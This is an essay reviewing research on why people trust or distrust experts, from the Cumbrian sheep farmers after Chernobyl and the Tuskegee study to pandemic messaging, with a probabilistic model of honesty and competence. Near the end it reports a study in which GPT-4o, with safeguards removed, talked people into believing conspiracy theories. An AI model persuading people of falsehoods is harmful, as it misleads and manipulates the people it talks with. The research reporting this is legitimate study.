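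Higher agreement among scientists made those who accepted the consensus seem both more skilled and more biased, which makes sense because a field can agree after finding the truth or because its members all lean the same way. About a quarter of participants believed in human-caused warming less, on average, as agreement rose. Changes in the scientists' perceived skill predicted these reversals, while party and other demographic traits did not. Orchinik and colleagues also gave some participants a paragraph on the long history and methods of climate science, which made the scientists in the consensus seem more skilled and increased belief by about 2.4 points out of 100. Showing competence therefore still helped a little, at least through a track record rather than another title.

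Van der Linden and colleagues argue against cultural cognition because it predicts that consensus messages will divide people further, and they mostly have not. This doesn't settle the question, because Kahan's later account allows people to ignore unwelcome evidence without moving away from it. But on that account sceptics should not change their views, whereas in Većkalov and Geiger's 27-country experiment the consensus message worked better among right-leaning people and those with less trust in climate scientists. Loyalty clearly influences whom people call an expert, but the case that it leaves them unable to learn from the other side's experts is much weaker.

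### Science-related populism

The people Kahan describes still want expert advice. He and Lewandowsky have both found that opposing groups agree that scientific consensus should guide policy, so the groups' dispute is over who the experts are. Other people doubt that experts should have the last word at all. The communication researchers Niels Mede and Mike Schäfer call this attitude *science-related populism*. *Who supports science-related populism?* defines it as the belief that virtuous ordinary people are in conflict with an immoral academic elite, and that the people's common sense should outrank the elite's knowledge.

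Mede, Schäfer and Tobias Füchslin developed the SciPop Scale to measure science-related populism. The scale has eight statements, two for each of four ideas: that ordinary people are good, that scientists are a self-serving elite, that the public should have a say in research, and that common sense is a better guide to truth. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, a large survey, quotes the statement "Ordinary people are of good and honest character." *The role of worldviews, radicalization risk factors, and personality in harassment*, a study of people who harass scientists, quotes another, "We should rely more on common sense and less on scientific studies." A person's overall score is the lowest of their scores on the four ideas, so someone who thinks scientists are selfish but prefers studies to common sense does not count as a populist.

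Cologna and colleagues (2025) reported that, in the 68-country survey of 69,534 people, those with stronger populist attitudes trusted scientists less. So did people with a high *social dominance orientation*, a preference for some groups to rank above others that resembles the hierarchical end of Kahan's first scale. In *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) argued that people in different countries use the survey's answer scales differently, so the same score need not mean the same amount of trust. When they reanalysed the data to adjust for this, both links almost disappeared, and 62 of the 68 countries changed places in the ranking, though mostly by a little.

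The reanalysis shows that the link with populism depends on how researchers measure trust, but it is weak evidence that there is no link. Yang and Ma could adjust the answers on scientists' competence and openness but not those on integrity, so they left integrity out. Populists mainly accuse scientists of serving themselves, a complaint about honesty that a measure without integrity would largely miss. Yang and Ma also controlled for trust in the scientific method, which people who prefer common sense to studies presumably lack. Cologna and colleagues had used the same controls and still found a link, so the controls cannot explain the whole disagreement.

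Comparisons within one country avoid the problem of translation between countries. Among Americans asked about federal science agencies and the budget cuts proposed in early 2025, populist attitudes predicted distrust better than conservatism did. Kahan would advise sending a conservative scientist to a conservative audience. But a populist may distrust even a conservative professor for being a professor, and might listen more readily to a neighbour.

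## The case that distrust of experts is often reasonable

Kahan, Mede and Schäfer look for the source of distrust in the listener, while other scholars start with what the experts have done. Whatever their values, people have good reason to doubt officials who have misled them before or who gain when people believe them.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that institutions should not simply try to raise trust, because trusting someone dishonest or incompetent is a mistake. People need to trust the speakers who deserve it and not the rest, which requires evidence they can check. In a later talk, she said she trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it has made itself vulnerable to her. It takes socks back without asking questions, so selling bad ones would cost it money.

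An institution that has earned distrust should therefore change how it behaves before it looks for a better spokesman. If a company profits when a furniture restorer switches solvents, sending a friendlier chemist to recommend the switch does not remove the conflict of interest.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

Much of the evidence for this view comes from case studies. One of the best known, *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, by the sociologist Brian Wynne (1992), reports interviews with hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. That May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the hills. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned farmers in the affected areas from moving or slaughtering sheep, but assured them that the ban would last only three weeks. Most hill lambs would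 not be ready to sell until after that. When the three weeks were over, the government extended the ban indefinitely. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that the restrictions initially covered more than four million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock, and that the last of them ended in 2012.

The forecast made sense if the grass was clean. In May, the agriculture ministry had found caesium at one and a half times the legal limit in Cumbrian samples. Lambs lose about half of their caesium every 12 days, so a lamb at that level should fall below the limit in about a week. The scientists expected clean grass because their research was on lowland clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of plants. The Cumbrian hills are mostly acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the lambs kept eating it.

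This was a failure of competence, but the scientists' conduct also made farmers doubt their honesty. The scientists had made the forecast without qualification and did not admit a serious mistake when it failed. They kept advising farmers to hold on to their lambs because levels would soon drop. Farmers who followed the advice missed the deadline for compensation, and Wynne found many who accused the scientists of conspiring with the government against hill farming.

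The farmers also knew things that the scientists did not. Officials told them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, but hill farms have so little valley grass that a full flock would strip it within days. Scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on hillside plots and fenced in sheep to measure the effect. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

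The deepest disagreement was over where the caesium came from. The area that stayed contaminated lay next to Sellafield, a nuclear site formerly called Windscale, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists attributed the new deposits to Chernobyl because the ratio of two caesium isotopes was about two to one, as in fresh fuel, whereas older material from Sellafield would show about ten to one. When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted this, many talked about the 1957 fire and the secrecy that followed. He did not at first see this as an answer, but then realized that they were judging the claim by the record of the people who made it.

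Farmers asked the ministry for hilltop caesium measurements from before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which would have helped to show whether some of the contamination was older. The ministry sent them figures from after the accident, and then older figures from the coast. The farmers reasoned that it either had the hilltop data and was hiding them, or had never collected any, which would have been negligent after the 1957 fire. Scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

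The farmers were right about grass and fences because they were experts on sheep, though they had no formal credentials. This does not show that laypeople can judge nuclear physics. The farmers had a sound reason for suspicion about the isotopes, but they could not measure how much of the caesium came from Sellafield, and one farmer thought the hot spots lay where steam from the cooling towers hit the hills. The basic facts about the scientists' errors are not in much doubt. Even Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, an unfriendly review of a book that includes the study, accepts that officials relied on a false model of the soil and that the scientists ignored the farmers' advice.

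Wynne attributes distrust only partly to the experts' record. He thinks trust also depends on people's social ties and identities, which brings him closer to Kahan. The farmers resented scientists who treated their skills as worthless, yet many kept quiet in public about Sellafield because relatives and neighbours worked there. But in Wynne's account, the scientists threatened the farmers' identity by the way they behaved, and could have behaved differently.

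Nisbet describes researchers from the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology who lived in the area and spoke plainly about what they did not know. Farmers came to trust them and the local ministry officials they dealt with in person. The farmers also helped the monitoring teams measure the sheep and discussed the readings with them, but never came to trust the central government. Nisbet worked on alternatives to the restrictions in the 1990s, so this is partly an insider's account. If it is accurate, the farmers were distinguishing trustworthy experts from untrustworthy ones, as O'Neill recommends, which suggests that they did not reject experts on principle.

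### The Tuskegee study

The scientists in Cumbria were overconfident and the officials secretive, but government doctors in Alabama deliberately deceived their patients for forty years. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service studied about 600 poor Black men in the Tuskegee area, roughly two-thirds of whom had syphilis, to observe the disease without treating it. The staff told them they had "bad blood", let them think they were getting treatment, and discouraged them from seeing other doctors. They also withheld penicillin, which became the standard treatment in the mid-1940s, although White (2020) notes in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* that some of the men received it. *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005) reports that by the time the press exposed the study, 28 men had died directly of syphilis, 40 of the participants' wives had caught it and 19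 of their children had been born with it.

In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, the economists Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) tried to measure how the 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee study affected Black men's health. They needed to separate this effect from everything else that changed in the 1970s, and they reasoned that the news would matter most to people who resembled the victims and lived near them. So they compared older Black men with white men and with Black women, before and after 1972, and checked whether any gap that opened up was wider closer to Tuskegee.

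After the Tuskegee syphilis study was exposed, Black men aged 45 to 74 had about 1.3 fewer contacts with doctors a year relative to white men, and about one fewer relative to Black women, for each standard deviation closer they lived to Tuskegee. These were falls of 20–30% from their earlier average. For the same difference in distance, their death rates rose by about 3.5% relative to white men and 7% relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980. In a 1998 survey, Black men living nearer Tuskegee were more distrustful of doctors, which fits the explanation that distrust kept them from seeking care.

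Other researchers doubt the estimate. In The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?*, Aaron Carroll calls the work impressive but is reluctant to infer causation, mainly because the effect appeared in Black men but not in Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker reply that most women had dealt with doctors during childbirth, which gave them better evidence of how doctors would treat them than a news story did. This is plausible, but it is also a convenient way to explain away the missing effect. Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, reanalysed the data and found no credible evidence that the study had raised Black men's death rates. Because the experts disagree, the 1.4-year estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

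The case for reasonable distrust does not depend on that figure. A Black man in Alabama who read the news in 1972 learned that government doctors had lied to men like him for decades, and he would have been foolish to ignore it. An intermediary that the community had reason to trust, the Tuskegee Institute, also made it easier for the Public Health Service to deceive the men in the study. White points out that the institute and two local hospitals, all Black-run, coordinated the research locally. The institute also paid out the burial money that helped to attract participants.

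### Overconfident advice in the pandemic

The philosopher Maya Goldenberg extends the argument to vaccines in her book *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021). She thinks parents hesitate mainly because they distrust the institutions behind the vaccines, sometimes in response to racism in medicine or the commercial interests of drug companies. Public health officials often assume instead that these parents misunderstand the science, reason badly or have turned against expertise. More facts from the institutions will not help much if parents doubt the institutions themselves.

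*Britain talks trust in science* (Herrick, Tryl and Henderson, 2026) gives some support to this diagnosis. It reports on surveys and focus groups that the polling organization More in Common ran for Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research. 84% of Britons had at least some trust in science, but only 34% trusted it "a lot", compared with 63% in a 2020 survey. The 2020 survey reached people by landline at the height of the pandemic, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Among those who now saw scientists as less trustworthy, 38% said science had become too associated with politics and 31% gave money and corporate funding as a reason.

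In the focus groups, some people said that officials had presented pandemic advice as more certain than it was. Those with little trust in science often said this was when they lost it. One data analyst took the vaccine without much thought and later wondered how much science was behind it. Herrick and colleagues suggest that admitting uncertainty may build more lasting trust, even if fewer people follow the advice at the time.

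They did not test that suggestion, and many listeners say they want something else. Two-thirds of Britons preferred clear instructions from scientists to an explanation of the trade-offs. Clear instructions led by 51 percentage points among people who trusted science, and still led by 23 among those with little or no trust in it. In *Trust is not a given*, Philippa Michael, who leads Wellcome's public initiatives team, sides with O'Neill. She writes that scientists should spend less effort correcting the public and more on their own practices, for example by publishing who funds and governs their work before anyone asks.

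### A model of a distrustful listener

Two probabilities can express the reasoning behind this view. Suppose a listener hears a speaker endorse a claim and has no other evidence about it. The listener estimates the probability *c* that the speaker judges the claim correctly (competence) and the probability *h* that the speaker reports that judgement (honesty). With probability 1 − *h*, the speaker endorses the claim regardless of that judgement, as a company spokesman might.

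If the claim is true, the listener hears an endorsement when the speaker is honest and right, or when the speaker would have endorsed it anyway. The probability of this is *hc* + (1 − *h*). If the claim is false, the listener hears one when the speaker is honest but wrong, or again would have endorsed it anyway, with probability *h*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *h*). The endorsement therefore multiplies the listener's odds by

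[*hc* + (1 − *h*)] / [*h*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *h*)].

This is the likelihood ratio Kahan used for Daphne and Rita, calculated from the listener's opinion of the speaker. Suppose the furniture restorer starts 30% confident that the solvent is dangerous, which is odds of about 0.43 to 1.

| Who endorses the claim | *c* | *h* | Odds multiplied by | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted expert | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.8 | 81% |
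| Distrusted expert | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.38 | 37% |
| Distrusted expert with better credentials | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.42 | 38% |
| Trusted layperson | 0.75 | 0.95 | 2.7 | 53% |

The distrusted expert knows as much as the trusted one but hardly changes the restorer's mind, because he thinks she would probably endorse the claim even if it were false. Better credentials would barely help, since even if she were never wrong, her endorsement would multiply his odds by only 1/(1 − *h*), or 1.43, leaving him 38% confident. If she persuaded him that she was honest half the time, he would be 44% confident, even if she became no more competent. The trusted layperson is wrong five times as often as either expert but still persuades him more than the distrusted expert does.

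In the model, a single exposed error can also sharply reduce an expert's influence. Suppose a farmer gives a government scientist *c* and *h* of 0.95, and the scientist firmly endorses a forecast that turns out to be false. An honest scientist would do that only 5% of the time, and a dishonest one always would. Bayes' theorem then cuts the farmer's estimate of *h* from 0.95 to 0.49. The scientist's next endorsement will raise a 30% belief to 44%, compared with 81% before the error.

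Suppose the scientist had said that nobody had studied caesium in peat and that the forecast had only a 60% chance of being right. The farmer would have expected an honest scientist to be wrong 40% of the time, so the failure would have reduced *h* only to 0.88. The next endorsement, on a subject where the farmer still trusts the scientist's competence, would leave him 72% confident in the claim. This is the case for admitting uncertainty, although the farmer gives a hedged forecast less weight at the start.

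The model leaves out goodwill, so it cannot represent advice that is right about the caesium but would ruin the farm. In the model, distrusted experts fail to persuade people but do not push them the other way. As long as listeners think the speaker is right more often than not, an endorsement never makes a claim seem less likely to them. It would backfire only if they thought the speaker preferred to endorse false claims, or if they held some other belief that the model omits. John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky have fitted a more detailed model of this kind to people's answers about climate change, and experiments on funding have measured how much credibility speakers lose by having an interest in the matter.

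### Admissions, joint letters and go-betweens

A *statement against interest* is a claim that appears to disadvantage the speaker. Suppose the chemist, whose company sells a rival product, tells the restorer that his old solvent is safe. In the model, a dishonest speaker always says what suits her, so only an honest one would say this. However little the restorer trusted her before, the odds that the solvent is safe are therefore multiplied by *c*/(1 − *c*), which is 19 when *c* is 0.95. If he was 30% confident that it was safe, he is now 89% confident. She has persuaded him more than the trusted expert in the table could, because even that expert might have been dishonestly saying what suited him.

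The effect depends on the restorer seeing no hidden benefit to the chemist. He might wonder whether her company is about to buy the firm that makes the solvent. If he puts the probability that she is honest at 0.30, and thinks one dishonest chemist in ten would have a reason like this to call the solvent safe, his confidence that it is safe will be 64% rather than 89%. If he decides that the statement served her interests all along, he will treat it as an ordinary endorsement, and his confidence will be 37%.

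Extra signatures on a joint letter may add little if the signers' motives are linked. If ten distrusted experts had separate motives and judged the claim independently, the restorer could multiply his odds by 1.38 ten times, which would raise his confidence from 30% to 91%. But if all ten work for the same company, he may think that either all of them are free to speak or none of them are. The ceiling of 1/(1 − *h*) then applies to the whole letter, so his confidence cannot exceed 38% however many people sign. A unanimous letter can even persuade him slightly less than a single endorsement. Ten honest experts who are each right 95% of the time would all endorse a true claim only about 60% of the time, so unanimity makes him slightly more suspicious that the company decided what they would say, and his confidence rises only to 35%. Orchinik and colleagues' participants likewise saw more bias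 where scientists agreed more.

Condorcet's theorem applies only when experts judge independently, so a letter signed by people with different employers and politics should be more credible than one with more signatures from a single industry.

Trusted intermediaries who only repeat what an expert said give listeners no more reason to believe it than the expert does. Suppose the restorer has already heard the chemist and knows that his pastor passes on whatever she says. The pastor, however honest, would have repeated the claim whether it was true or false, so hearing it from him should not change the restorer's mind. If the restorer hears the claim only from the pastor but knows where it came from, he should give it the weight he gives the chemist, whom he distrusts, which puts his confidence in the claim at 37%.

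An intermediary adds something only if listeners think he has checked either the claim or the expert. If the pastor checked the claim independently and was as reliable as the trusted layperson in the table, his endorsement on top of the chemist's would bring the restorer's confidence in the claim to 61%. The pastor could instead check the chemist, for example by finding out who pays her and whether she has published results that her employer disliked. If this raised the restorer's estimate of her honesty from 0.30 to 0.80, her endorsement alone would bring his confidence to 63%. Most intermediaries are better placed to check the expert, since a pastor can ask about someone's interests without knowing any toxicology.

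These results describe an ideal listener. Real people may forget where the pastor got his information, as Hovland and Weiss's readers seemed to do with *Pravda*, and then an intermediary who has checked nothing will still persuade them. O'Neill would object to relying on such forgetting, because it works just as well for a false claim.

### Distrust that is mistaken

The model shows what someone should believe given their estimate of a speaker's honesty, but that estimate can be wrong. Anyone who can lower it from 0.95 to 0.30 will reduce the effect of an endorsement from 81% to 37% without refuting anything the experts said. Some companies have tried something like this. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a memo about the evidence that smoking causes disease. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik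 Conway, describes how a small group of scientists helped cast doubt on the harms of tobacco and later on climate change, partly by attacking the integrity of other researchers. A smoker who believed such attacks might have reasoned correctly from them, kept smoking, and died of lung cancer.

People can also direct justified suspicion at the wrong speakers. Some parents who were reasonably worried about drug companies' profits turned to Andrew Wakefield, the British doctor who suggested in 1998 that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. The journalist Brian Deer later revealed that lawyers preparing to sue the vaccine's manufacturers had been paying Wakefield. By the parents' own standard, he deserved less trust than most of the doctors they rejected. In Herrick and colleagues' focus groups, people often extended their distrust of politicians to any scientist who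 appeared alongside them, whether or not the scientist deserved it.

The men who stayed away from doctors after the Tuskegee study became public in 1972 had an excellent reason to distrust the Public Health Service, but most local doctors had no part in the study. The men could not easily tell which doctors were safe, so some caution was reasonable. However, people who avoid doctors also miss experiences that might change their minds, such as those that Alsan and Wanamaker think reassured Black women, so distrust can last long after the conduct that caused it has stopped.

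The British survey provides the clearest evidence that distrust is not simply a response to how experts behave. More in Common divides the public into seven groups by their values, and two of the largest reacted in opposite ways to the scientists they saw on television during the pandemic. Rooted Patriots, who want security and feel that politicians have overlooked them, usually find scientists remote, and 37% said that scientists think they are better than other people. Only 16% said this of the scientists who worked on COVID-19, while 46% said those scientists had seen themselves as equal to others. Dissenting Disruptors, who put more weight on individual freedom, thought less of the COVID-19 scientists than of scientists in general. Both groups were judging the same briefings, so the difference must come largely from the values and attitudes they already held, as Kahan would expect.

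People come to a briefing with their own experience of officials as well as their values. One way to tell which is behind their distrust is to see whether it changes with the speaker's record. The Cumbrian farmers distrusted the central ministry but trusted local scientists who admitted what they did not know, as we would expect if they were responding to conduct. Someone who distrusts every scientist equally, including those with nothing to gain, is probably responding to something else, and may not trust an institution more if it becomes more honest.

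Institutions also take a long time to become trustworthy. The farmers still distrusted central government 26 years after Chernobyl, but a health agency in an epidemic may have only weeks. In the University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust*, Chen, a co-author of research on Tuskegee and COVID-19 vaccination, recommends that institutions "correct the wrong" and meanwhile work through people such as faith and civic leaders. By the model's logic, those leaders will deserve their audience's confidence only if the institution lets them question its experts and say publicly when the answers are bad.

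## The case that the argument matters more than the speaker

A health agency that cannot earn people's trust within weeks can still give them reasons for its advice. Some political scientists think reasons work better than most communicators expect, because opponents of a claim respond to good evidence in much the same way as its supporters. If so, a furniture restorer who distrusts a chemist may still change his mind about a solvent when she shows him measurements of the harm it does.

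### Persuasion in parallel

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2021) argues that when people see new facts or arguments about a policy, nearly all of them move a little in the direction of the information. Supporters and opponents stay about as far apart as they started. An opinion article, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding typically shifts opinion by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Ten days later, a third to a half of the effect remains. In the one study where Coppock checked again after 30 days, the effect had not shrunk further.

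One of his examples is an experiment he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby on a *Wall Street Journal* article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. Some people read the article and others read nothing, and all rated a flat tax on a seven-point scale. Among 860 people recruited through an online job site, the article raised Republicans' support by 1.13 points and Democrats' by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29.

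Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats in both samples, so Coppock is generous in calling the two parties' responses similar. One of the estimates, 0.29, is too small to distinguish from zero. After ten days, the online Republicans had kept 80% of their shift, or about 0.9 points, and the online Democrats 58%, or about 0.3 points. The Democrats did move towards a Republican senator's position, but the results would also fit if they had given his arguments half weight because of who he was.

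The evidence against backfire is stronger. Much of the belief in backfire comes from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed research and reported that their views had become more extreme. But the participants judged their own change, and the experiment had no comparison group that read something else. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports three large survey experiments that randomly assigned information and found no backfire, even in conditions where the theories predicted it. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and found none either. Coppock suspects that researchers have mistaken dislike of a message or its author for a failure to persuade, although people can resent an article and still be slightly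 persuaded by it.

However, these findings are about listeners rather than speakers. Everyone who read the flat-tax article knew that Paul had written it, so the experiment cannot show how persuasive a different author would have been. Coppock also limits his claim to facts and arguments, excluding group cues, meaning information about which groups support a position. He accepts that these cues can push opposing groups in opposite directions. If Kahan is right that people see some scientists as members of the other side, those scientists provide a group cue whenever they speak.

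### Arguments against a party leader's position

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether people are less persuaded by a message when they know their party's leader disagrees with it. They surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020, using 24 policy issues and 48 messages. On each issue, participants saw their own leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. MIT's announcement of the study, *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), describes one message for Trump voters, which cited a Senate report to argue that waterboarding rarely produces reliable intelligence. Some of its readers also learned that Trump supported the practice.

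In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the messages did. But a message shifted opinion by about the same amount whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed with it. People seemed to treat the message and the leader's position as separate pieces of information and add them together. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*.

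This is good evidence that people loyal to one source can still be influenced by another. It is weaker evidence about distrusted speakers, because the messages did not come from anyone the participants had reason to dislike. The leaders' positions also came without the supporting arguments that partisan media usually supply. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* suggests that evidence has less effect in more hostile settings.

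In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) played people speeches for and against immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and compared the responses with those to an actor's recordings of the same speeches. Hearing the president himself added to the effect of the words only when he said something unexpected to members of his own party. People from the other party apparently responded to the president much as they did to the actor. The exception is useful for choosing a messenger, because it means a leader can bring followers to a position they did not expect him to hold.

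### Endorsements and information during the pandemic

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compared speakers and information more directly, in ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents between 2020 and 2022. Some experiments named a person who endorsed the COVID-19 vaccine. Others mentioned guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or gave facts about the virus and vaccines. The table lists changes in the share of people who intended to vaccinate or, for masks, who supported the recommended policy.

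| Message | Respondents | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses vaccine, October 2020 | All adults | −9.2 |
| Anthony Fauci endorses vaccine, October 2020 | All adults | +5.5 |
| Biden endorses vaccine, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −9.7 |
| Obama endorses vaccine, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −10.9 |
| CDC mask guidance, June 2021 | All adults | +6.0 |
| CDC mask guidance, September 2021 | All adults | +1.5 |
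| Figures on hospital cases and contagiousness, September 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Winter surge and booster message, October 2022 | Vaccinated adults without a booster | +8.3 |
| Same message, about boosters for their children | Parents of vaccinated children | +16.2 |

Trump's endorsement discouraged Democrats and encouraged strong Republicans. Official guidance and factual information had similar effects across parties when they had any effect. Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that facts and official guidance are safer than endorsements by politicians.

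The wording of the messages complicates this conclusion. In the mask experiments, the researchers added only the phrase "Following CDC recommendations" to one of the answers, without an argument. The booster message told people that doctors and researchers were warning of a winter surge, and that the CDC reported vaccines and boosters to be the best protection. Both messages are closer to appeals to expert authority than to appeals to evidence. Their success, along with Fauci's in 2020, supports replacing politicians with medical experts more than it supports replacing experts with arguments.

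The results for unvaccinated people also count against this view. In September 2021 the researchers told them that more than 90% of Americans in hospital with COVID-19 were unvaccinated and that the Delta variant was twice as contagious as the original virus. Coppock has facts like these in mind, but they had no detectable effect compared with a vaguer warning. The people who responded to the booster message had already accepted the vaccine once.

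### Experts and ordinary users on social media

If speakers matter less than people think, experts should have only a small advantage over anyone else who makes the same claim. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing* (Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies that compared health experts with ordinary social media users. In ten of the 14 experiments on persuasion, the expert was more persuasive or credible. In three there was no overall difference, and in one the expert seemed less credible. In that experiment, which used TikTok videos about depression and suicide, viewers found a clinical psychologist less credible than a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom, and citing a scientific source did not help the psychologist.

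The average advantage for experts was 0.20 standard deviations, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.39. Experts had no consistent advantage in getting people to share their posts. Of 17 comparisons, seven favoured experts, four favoured ordinary users and six found no difference.

The quality of this research is mixed. Simmonds and colleagues scored 31 papers on their methods and excluded the nine that scored below 75%. In the remaining experiments, most participants were American, many studies tested a single claim, and the effects varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Three of the ten experiments favouring experts were by Simmonds and co-authors, with about 100 participants each. Some experiments found that experts did worse than ordinary users when the experts had few followers or gave impractical advice, but the experiment on followers had only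 63 participants.

Most of the experiments kept the words the same and changed only the name, picture or credentials, so the small average effect does not show that arguments persuade better than speakers. The experiments also compared experts with strangers, who may have useful experience of an illness. An expert whom people actively distrust could be much less persuasive than either.

### Evidence and trust in the same message

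In *The doctor knows or the evidence shows*, Kikut, Zalm and Trzebiński (2023) tested evidence and trust together by asking 398 American parents to read a quotation from a fictional doctor who recommended the COVID-19 vaccine for children. One version was a single sentence of recommendation. In a second, the doctor also mentioned having vaccinated their own children. A third cited clinical trials with thousands of children, in which the vaccine was over 91% effective and fewer than 0.01% had serious side effects. The fourth combined the personal statement with the evidence.

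Parents rated how persuasive the quotation was on a six-point scale. The bare recommendation scored 3.67, the personal statement 4.36, the evidence 4.39 and the combination 4.44. Evidence added 0.72 points to a bare recommendation but only 0.08 when the doctor had already given parents a reason for trust. Parents' own beliefs about the vaccine followed a similar pattern, but the sample was too small to establish it. Kikut and colleagues suggest that experts who cannot win people's trust can rely on evidence instead.

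A simpler explanation for the small gain from combining the personal statement with the evidence is that the researchers shortened both to keep the three longer quotations the same length, so parents read less of each. Their suggestion also requires that parents who distrusted doctors responded to the evidence as much as others did, which the researchers did not test. The personal statement is itself evidence of the doctor's honesty, like the Czech doctors' wish to be vaccinated themselves.

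In an experiment on AI's energy use, the source of the message hardly mattered. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about how AI could save energy in buildings, to read about how much electricity it might consume, or to read nothing. They attributed each text to either scientists or the news. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

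The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from scientists and 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from scientists and 30.4 when it came from the news. Of the many other outcomes, the messenger significantly affected only people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

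The manipulation was slight, though, since the versions differed by only a few words and a link. The news articles reported scientists' findings, so most readers had little reason to believe one version and doubt the other. A text from a company that sells AI, or from a campaign against data centres, would have been a harder test.

### Conversations with a chatbot

People who believe conspiracy theories often distrust official sources, so they are a difficult audience for any expert. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded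 two months later. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the chatbot's claims and rated 99% of them true.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that the chatbot succeeded because of the facts and evidence it gave, rather than because people saw it as neutral or because it was patient and polite. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed the chatbot's instructions in several ways, and found that it stopped reducing belief when they prevented it from using facts and evidence. In an experiment with 955 people, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a human expert. Both groups became less confident in their beliefs, with no significant difference between them.

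These results are among the best evidence for the view, because the audience was resistant and the researchers varied both the content and the supposed speaker. But neither label named a speaker believers would probably see as part of the conspiracy, such as a government agency. The chatbot could also answer each person's own reasons at length, which gave it an advantage over most experts.

A 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, shows that the same method can spread falsehoods. They asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief in the theory as effectively as it lowered it. It was much less able to promote the theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

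People were evidently responding to what looked like evidence, and many could not tell whether it was sound. So listeners who are given evidence still have to trust someone. The furniture restorer cannot repeat the chemist's measurements, so he has to believe that she reported them honestly. Her measurements still give him more reason to believe her than a bare endorsement would, because other people can check them and expose her if she made them up.

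### Audiences who can stop listening

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to read or listen. Kikut and colleagues made parents stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, and Brodeur and colleagues excluded people who could not say what the study was about. Outside an experiment, people who distrust a speaker can stop listening before they hear the argument.

In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discuss Coppock's book. John Sides objects that in survey experiments "we force people to consume that information". Outside experiments, he points out, the opinions of Democrats and Republicans often do not move in parallel, and on many issues they have grown further apart. He adds that field experiments probably produce smaller effects than survey experiments. Eunji Kim notes that most political messages include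 the group cues that Coppock sets aside. Diana Mutz complains that researchers using survey experiments rarely check whether participants believed the information, which is where distrust of the speaker would most likely appear.

Andrew Little replies that the parties can drift apart without reasoning differently, because they see different information. Coppock also thinks unequal exposure to information is one of the main reasons groups disagree. Sides grants that opinion has sometimes moved broadly in parallel, and cites American attitudes to gay rights and marijuana legalization.

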